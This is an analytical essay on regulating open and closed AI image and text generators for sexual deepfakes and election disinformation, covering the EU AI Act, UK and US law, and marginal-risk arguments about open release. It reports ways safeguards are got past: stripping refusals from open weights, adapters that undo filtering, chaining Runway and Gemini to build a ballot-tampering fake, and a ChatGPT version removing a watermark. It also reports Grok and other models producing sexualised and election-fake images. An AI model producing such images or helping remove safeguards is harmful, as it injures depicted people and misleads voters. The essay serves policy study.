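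But a user who wants nudity doesn't have to do the retraining. Somebody else has usually published an adapter, and loading it takes a few clicks. The regulation does not settle whether "significant" refers to the user's effort or to the size of the technical change, and for open image models this is the most important ambiguity in the ban's wording. A developer must plan for every popular adapter if effort counts, but can rely on filtered training pictures if the size of the change counts, even when an adapter that defeats the filtering is easy to find.

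The company must also respond to misuse that it learns about. The European Union limits this duty to what is reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how the provider released it. The company can repair its demo, publish a safer version and ask hosts to remove bad copies. It can't repair copies on other people's computers, and the duty described in the recital doesn't appear to cover them.

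The ban may not cover older releases, because the Act defines placing on the market as the *first* time someone makes a system available there. On a literal reading, an editor released in 2024 was placed on the market before the ban existed, even if people still download it every day. A regulator would probably resist that reading, because it would protect the tools that prompted the ban.

### An altered copy

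Suppose a user uploads an adapter that makes an image generator produce sexual pictures of a particular actress, and gives it an explicit name. Under the Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the name is strong evidence of that purpose.

A blander name might defeat that argument, as it may have done under Hugging Face's own rules. It helps less here because the publisher can still fail the test for general systems if the adapter reliably produces sexual pictures on request and has no safeguards.

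The publisher has better defences than a bland name, though. One is that an adapter is not a system. Another is that making something available on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. A business that gives away a model to attract customers meets that test, but a hobbyist who uploads one file and earns nothing may not. The uploaders in Hawkins and colleagues' study earned almost nothing in tips, so many makers of these files might fall outside the ban.

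A website that charges customers to undress someone in a photograph has neither defence, whether it runs an open model or a closed one. It sells a finished system whose purpose is to produce nude images.

### A private user

A teenager who uses AI on his own computer to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph is using a system for the forbidden purpose. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses a system "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", and a separate provision exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations. Alexandersson writes that such home use breaks Article 5 directly, which is hard to reconcile with either provision, but he adds that cases like this will mostly fall under national criminal law.

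The AI Act's exception for personal activity doesn't cover someone who makes deepfakes for paying customers, and it may not cover someone who posts a picture on an open website. EU data protection law has a similar exception, and in 2003 the EU's top court held in *Lindqvist* that it doesn't cover publishing people's details on the open internet. Courts might interpret the AI Act the same way, but they don't have to.

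National law varies. Alexandersson names three Swedish offences that could apply: unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography. Germany had no separate offence for sexual deepfakes when AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* appeared, but its justice ministry was drafting a bill. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise producing a sexual deepfake and then making it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to punish someone who makes one and keeps it private.

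### Guidance, enforcement and fines

The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* invites comments on them until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines may resolve some of these doubts for regulators, but only the courts can give a definitive answer.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. A national authority would therefore usually supervise a small undressing service that runs on someone else's open model, and the EU's 27 countries may not pursue such services equally hard.

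The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. An undressing service with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which might be less than it earns in a month. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The fines are therefore much more likely to change the behaviour of a large company that is careless with a general product than of a small one with an abusive purpose, although regulators can also order a system off the market.

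The Commission has also started with the routes customers use to reach undressing apps. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop these apps from spreading. Its announcement doesn't mention any model host. The AI Act keeps the existing liability rules, under which a host is generally not liable for illegal files it doesn't know about. Victims and campaigners can do a lot to make the ban work by sending hosts precise complaints, which give them that knowledge. They can also complain to the authorities or go straight to court.

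### Britain and the United States

British and American law focus more on the image than on the AI system. The table compares what each covers, but omits the national laws of EU countries and American state laws.

| Conduct | EU ban | England and Wales | US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a sexual deepfake of an adult at home | Probably not covered | Offence | Not covered |
| Publishing it online | Not covered as such | Offence | Offence in most cases |
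| Selling an undressing service | Banned | Government announced a ban in December 2025 | Not covered |
| Possessing a generator made for child abuse imagery | Not covered as such | Offence under the Crime and Policing Bill | Not covered |

Making an indecent image of a child has long been a crime in England and Wales, and since the 1990s the offence has covered computer-made images that look like photographs. Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent became a specific offence in January 2024. Creating one, or asking someone else to, became an offence in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Someone who creates one for private use therefore commits a crime even if they never share it, whereas the EU ban may not cover them.

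Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to create, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it avoids the EU's question of whether a file is a system. The offence would cover an adapter trained on photographs of a victim, even if it never left the owner's computer. It would cover a general image generator only if someone had adapted it for this purpose.

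In November 2025 the British government added a power to authorise developers and child safety organisations to test whether models can make such images, since an unauthorised test could be a crime. The EU ban allows the same kind of test, but only where a member state's law already provides a defence. In December, British ministers announced that they would also ban nudification tools. New British offences often take effect months after Parliament passes them, so anyone relying on the measures about tools and testing should check whether they are in force.

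The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, whether the picture is real or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish is also a crime. In what seems to be the first conviction under the Act, an Ohio man pleaded guilty in spring 2026 to charges that included publishing digital forgeries.

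The law covers a forgery only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a genuine picture. This leaves out unconvincing pictures, which can still humiliate someone.

Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation reasonably object that people will use false requests to take down lawful pictures, because a platform has only two days to decide and risks a penalty only if it leaves something up. Still, a deadline that starts with a victim's own request helps her more than a ban that depends on finding the person who trained the model. The Act doesn't reach that person, because it doesn't regulate models or the making of pictures that are never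 published.

### The duty to mark AI output

The EU also requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Jarovsky quotes the rule, which covers text as well as images, audio and video. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market got an extension to 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

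Marks must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the rule does not cover tools that only help with standard editing. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission issued guidelines on this and related duties in July. Open-source systems are not exempt, but a developer who publishes only weights can again argue that a model is not a system. A home user can still leave the mark out.

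Deployers have a separate duty to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and that AI produced or altered any text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. CopyCop's articles would not qualify, as nobody seems to have read them before publication. The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU if people use the output inside it. A French-language site run from Moscow would therefore have to label its AI content, though an operator that posed as a French newspaper is unlikely to do so.

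### Why most political lies stay lawful

The EU AI Act's marking and disclosure rules do not make false stories illegal. Under the Act, a campaigner may publish an invented article without a label if it was written by hand, or with a proper label if it was generated by AI.

Lawmakers hesitate to ban political deepfakes because somebody would have to decide what is true, and that person may work for the government being criticised. Many political claims are also partly true, or are predictions or jokes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the case of a man who had lied about receiving a military medal, the US Supreme Court ruled that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. European courts allow more restrictions, but they too are wary of punishing political speech. Sexual deepfakes are easier to forbid because a court can establish who is in the picture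 and whether she consented without taking a side in an election.

The exceptions are mostly narrow and older than AI. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, and fraud law covers lies told for money, so using a cloned voice to trick someone into a bank transfer is a crime whatever software produced it. Britain also has specific rules against a few political lies. Under the Representation of the People Act 1983, for example, a person commits an offence if, to get one candidate elected, they knowingly publish a false report that another has withdrawn. The offence is the same whether they used an uncensored model, a hosted one or no AI at all. But the police must first find the author, and a conviction comes long after polling day.

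### People the law can't easily reach

The AI Act binds any provider that offers its system in the EU, wherever the provider is established. This works well against companies with European customers, offices or bank accounts, which have something to lose, but badly against an uploader known only by a user name. The host may have the uploader's email address and some connection records, but the address could be disposable and the connection disguised. If the records lead to another country, an investigator needs help from that country's police, and its law may have no equivalent offence.

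Self-hosting removes most of the remaining evidence, because the person under investigation holds the only records. As Alexandersson notes, authorities won't monitor everybody's hard drives, so they will learn of local use mainly when someone shares the result, a victim complains, or another investigation uncovers it. He also worries that strict rules will push users towards anonymous developers abroad. Some will go, but every extra step deters casual users, as probably happened after Civitai's ban.

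People protected by a foreign state are the hardest for the law to reach. John Mark Dougan, the alleged operator of CopyCop, is under EU sanctions, which can freeze his assets and make it risky for Western companies to provide him with web hosting or payment services. But sanctions can't bring him to court while he stays in Moscow.

The teenager with a classmate's photograph is much easier to find, because his victim often knows him, the picture is on a phone at the same school, and the police are in the same town. The useful laws in his case are those against making and sharing the picture, because they apply whichever model he used and wherever its developer is based.

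## Does the added harm justify restricting open release?

Most laws against harmful synthetic media apply only once somebody has a model. A developer or government could act earlier by keeping some weights private, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a release adds. A release adds very little harm from written falsehoods, because public models already write them well enough. It probably adds more from sexual images and video, though nobody has measured how much.

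### What marginal risk measures

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. Nobody can observe how much harm would have happened without the release, so every estimate of marginal risk depends on a guess about what the people who misused the model would otherwise have done.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose people make 1,000 abusive images in a year with a newly released open-weight image editor. The table groups those images by what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private, first when closed services are careless and then after they improve.

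| Without the new editor | Careless closed services | Improved closed services |
|---|---|---|
| Made with a closed service | 450 | 150 |
| Made with an older open model | 350 | 550 |
| Made with ordinary editing software | 50 | 50 |
| Not made at all | 150 | 250 |

While closed services have lax safeguards, the release adds 150 images, or 15% of the total. After they improve, they refuse 300 requests that they would once have met. In this example, without the release, people would have made 200 of those images with an older open model and wouldn't have made the other 100. The marginal risk of the release therefore rises to 250 images, although the editor hasn't changed, so a low marginal risk may mean only that the alternatives are just as bad.

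A developer deciding whether to publish one new editor can fairly leave out the 350 images that people would have made with older open models, but a legislator judging open release as a practice has to count them, because earlier releases made those images possible. If no open models had ever existed, up to 500 of the 1,000 images might not exist, or up to 800 after closed services improve. These are upper limits, since some people would have found another tool. Each of ten developers can say truthfully that their own release adds little to the other nine, even if the ten releases together add a lot.

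The benefits of a new open model, like its harms, should be measured by what it adds to the models already available. If a hospital could do its work equally well with last year's open model, the new one adds nothing for that hospital. It would be unfair to compare the whole benefit of open models with only the added harm of the latest one, or their whole harm with only its added benefit.

Counting images also treats them all as equally harmful. A new editing tool might make images far more convincing without increasing their number.

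### What closed services already allow

xAI's chatbot Grok showed how much abuse a closed service can produce. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on the social network X in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, made the estimate of 3 million sexualised images that is often quoted. It used an AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that about 23,000 of them showed children.

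The newspaper's share was 41%. The Center's was higher, at 65%, partly because it also counted men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) allows a rough check. In its collection of more than 20,000 Grok images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's figure. None of these figures is a count of victims, because one woman may appear in many images and some images may show invented people.

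X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still be used to undress real people in images. An open image editor released on 10 January would have added little to what anyone on X could already do in seconds, but it would have added more if released a week later, at least for people who didn't know about the app.

Closed services make political fakes too. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, asked popular AI tools for deceptive election images, video and audio. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing fakes, including a picture of an invented raid on a voter registration drive. The institute repeated the image tests on six generators in October, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing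 than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one company. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta's AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

OpenAI was the company that improved, with ChatGPT now answering the requests with cartoons instead of realistic pictures. But NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), published within a week of those results, found that OpenAI's new image generator made false images about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results can be right, because the Brennan Center mostly asked for scenes and documents suggesting election fraud, while NewsGuard asked for pictures that spread false claims about candidates. The two groups also may not have tested the same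 version of the generator. OpenAI seems to have dealt with only one kind of fake. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that the generator also readily made false front pages of real newspapers about European leaders.

Someone who wants a fake needs only one service that will make it. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that some allowed anything while others were highly restricted. In an earlier test, NewsGuard gave three generators the same 20 prompts based on false stories. Grok produced usable images for 16, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E for 2. The average success rate was 45%, but a person who could use all three would have succeeded with at least 80% of the prompts.

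People can also combine services. When the Brennan Center asked Runway, a video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, Runway's tool made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then gave that picture to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did.

Models' compliance with requests for written persuasion varies just as much. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests for persuasion on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them without any jailbreak.

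All this lowers the marginal risk of open models today, but closed models are still easier to control. In October 2026 OpenAI caught Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for real outlets around the world. If the operatives had used a local model, the company would have had no records to examine. The Brennan Center also found that a fast version of ChatGPT would remove a "fictional" watermark from a forged government memo when a slower version refused to. OpenAI has since fixed this for every user, which no developer can do for copies of an open model on other people's computers.

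### The case for restriction

The argument for keeping weights private starts from the claims that nobody can undo a release, that users can remove the refusals, and that open models trail the best closed ones by only months. If all three are true, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon be available to everyone without guardrails.

An open release can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". This is a reason for caution, because a developer that withholds a model can still release it later. But waiting also delays everyone who would have used the model well, and old copies lose some of their appeal over time. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a developer who regrets a release can stop offering downloads, which slows the spread, and publish a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. This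 could work on users who want the latest model, but a forger whose old model already writes good fake news has no reason to upgrade.

Tests support the claim about refusals, and CTC at West Point, the counterterrorism centre at the US military academy, thinks people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model. A defender of open release can answer that closed models fail too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a company can block a prompt that gets past its safeguards, while an altered open model keeps working.

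Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are less than a year behind closed ones and that the gap is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* cites an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Even a few months can help defenders, because they can use the best closed models first. Security researchers told Michigan Public that companies can use closed models to find and repair security flaws before hackers with open models reach them. This argument is good for hacking but poor for deepfakes, which don't depend on a flaw that the victim could repair.

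The conclusion also holds only if restricting a model keeps its abilities from becoming widely available. One company's restrictions may achieve little if another company releases a similar model. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic warned might help people seeking weapons of mass destruction. By July 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was scoring higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so the scores don't show that R1 could give the same help. *Beyond the Binary* treats the example as a reason for common standards, but someone who doubts that American, Chinese and French developers will ever agree on standards could equally treat it as a reason not to restrict release.

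Those who favour restriction also argue from precaution. No one has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but *Beyond the Binary* warns against taking this as evidence of safety. That is a serious argument about biological weapons, where the first clear evidence could be a disaster. It applies much less to synthetic media, because the harms are frequent and individually smaller, and researchers can study them as they happen.

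### The case for openness

The literature on guardrails most directly demonstrates the benefit of open release to research. Arditi and colleagues needed to look inside models to find the refusal direction, and the filtering and tampering experiments required full control of the weights. Companies could give approved researchers that access to closed models. But the companies would choose the researchers, and they have little reason to choose ones who are likely to embarrass them.

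Open weights also let outsiders test a model without asking permission. The UK AI Security Institute calls open systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation" and lists widespread testing among their advantages. But outsiders can test a closed model's behavior without its weights, as the Brennan Center did when it found a gap in ChatGPT's watermarking, and the owner can then correct the model for everybody. Access to the weights matters when outsiders want to know what tampering would do or why a model behaves as it does. The developer of an open model can apply those findings only to the next version.

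Privacy is a stronger reason for open release, because a local model protects confidential files better than any hosting company's promise. The same privacy hides abuse, and no technical measure can provide it to doctors while denying it to people who make deepfakes. But developers can filter a local image editor's training pictures without making the editor less private.

Supporters also expect openness to help competition, because a start-up can build on a published model without paying a larger rival. The economic evidence is indirect. *Beyond the Binary* cites a European Commission estimate that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and a study estimating that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but neither figure measures open-weight AI. Some developers also publish weights out of self-interest, for instance to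 push down the price of a rival's product or to increase demand for something else they sell. Their customers may still benefit, and much of the benefit of openness could remain if only the most dangerous releases were restricted.

Makers of removal tools care most about the argument for local control over what a model will say. The developer of the automatic removal program told Michigan Public that letting a few companies set the limits creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He compares AI to a search engine and sees criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool. He has a point about political argument and fiction, since a government could pressure a handful of companies far more easily than millions of people running models at home.

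The comparison with a search engine works less well for pictures of real people. A search engine finds a page that already exists, and the company that runs it can remove the page from its results after a complaint. A generator on a private computer makes a new picture, and nobody receives complaints about it. Because the user controls what the model produces, the woman in the picture can no longer control how strangers see her.

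Some participants in this debate are neither for nor against open release. The UK AI Security Institute praises open models but calls withholding the weights of high-risk systems a strong defence. The expert reviews led by Bengio and colleagues describe benefits and dangers without endorsing a particular policy. Arditi has said he is torn about uncensored models, though that is a separate question from whether developers should publish weights. Hugging Face prefers light moderation, and its business depends on open release.

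### Abilities that are already public

Restricting future releases can't remove the models people already have. This matters more for synthetic media than for biology or hacking, where an attacker often needs the strongest model available.

Old models are enough to generate deceptive text. CopyCop probably relies on a small version of Llama 3, which dates from 2024. Much political deception doesn't need AI at all. Looking back at the 2024 American election, PolitiFact pointed out that prominent people with large followings can spread a false claim by repeating it. It also cited a study in which AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes.

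Sexual images are only partly different. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing research association, some websites claim to have sold AI-made nudes since 2018, to customers who need no technical skill or special hardware. Thousands of adapters that imitate real women work with image generators that are several years old. Even if every developer stopped publishing image models, people who kept these files could go on making such pictures.

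New releases can still make matters worse. Uploads of models imitating celebrities and the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made abuse videos both rose sharply as better generators came out. The releases may not have caused either increase, but both are consistent with the idea that quality and convenience attract more users. Bengio and colleagues also describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. If they are right, closed services would replace only part of what open models provide, and the marginal risk of a much better open video generator could be substantial.

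A ban on publishing new language models would therefore be a poor way to reduce fake news. The case for limits is stronger for generators that make realistic video or copy a person's likeness from one photograph, but only while older open models do these things badly, so each release weakens the case for restricting the next.

### Between open and closed

Staged release is a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A developer first offers a model as a hosted service or in a weaker version, watches how people use it, and publishes the full weights only if the results are acceptable.

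OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, partly because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news. It released four versions of increasing size over nine months and reported no strong evidence of misuse at the end. Before the largest version came out, two computer science graduates published their own copy of it. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but OpenAI could not control how long the delay lasted.

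Staged release would suit image editors better than it suited GPT-2, because abuse of image editors shows up quickly. Grok produced an estimated 190 sexualised pictures a minute, so a hosted trial with a few thousand users could have revealed the problem within a day. Such a trial wouldn't show what people will do once they can remove filters and add adapters, so the developer would have to test the effects of those changes separately.

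Another option is to give the weights only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A hospital or university could then work privately with a strong model. But the weights can leak. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers it approved, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Vetting works better when approved users run the model on the developer's computers, but then they lose the privacy that many of them wanted.

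Thresholds tie the decision to release a model openly to what the model can do. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers in which a developer may publish more as it demonstrates more safety. It notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models are about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule would make little sense. OpenAI used its own threshold when it tested gpt-oss's biology and hacking capabilities.

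For synthetic media, though, a threshold based on size or general ability would exempt many harmful models, such as a small image editor that undresses people on request. A more useful threshold would be based on the harmful behaviour itself. Before publishing an image editor, for example, a developer would have to show that it doesn't produce sexual pictures of the person in an uploaded photograph, both as released and after cheap fine-tuning or the addition of a common adapter. Few current editors would pass the second part, so a strict version of the rule would come close to a ban. A version that tested only the released editor would still stop developers from publishing models that produce these pictures without modification.

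CTC at West Point suggests similar tests of whether models still refuse harmful requests after attempts to remove their safeguards, along with duties for companies that run open models for paying customers. Regulators can find and fine those companies. Gizmodo reports that one Californian start-up was selling a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards a month after the original came out. GLM-5.3 is too large for a home computer, so most users need a company like this one to run it, and a regulator could require that company to keep records and block certain requests. These duties would not apply to someone who makes a nude picture of a classmate with a small generator on his own laptop.
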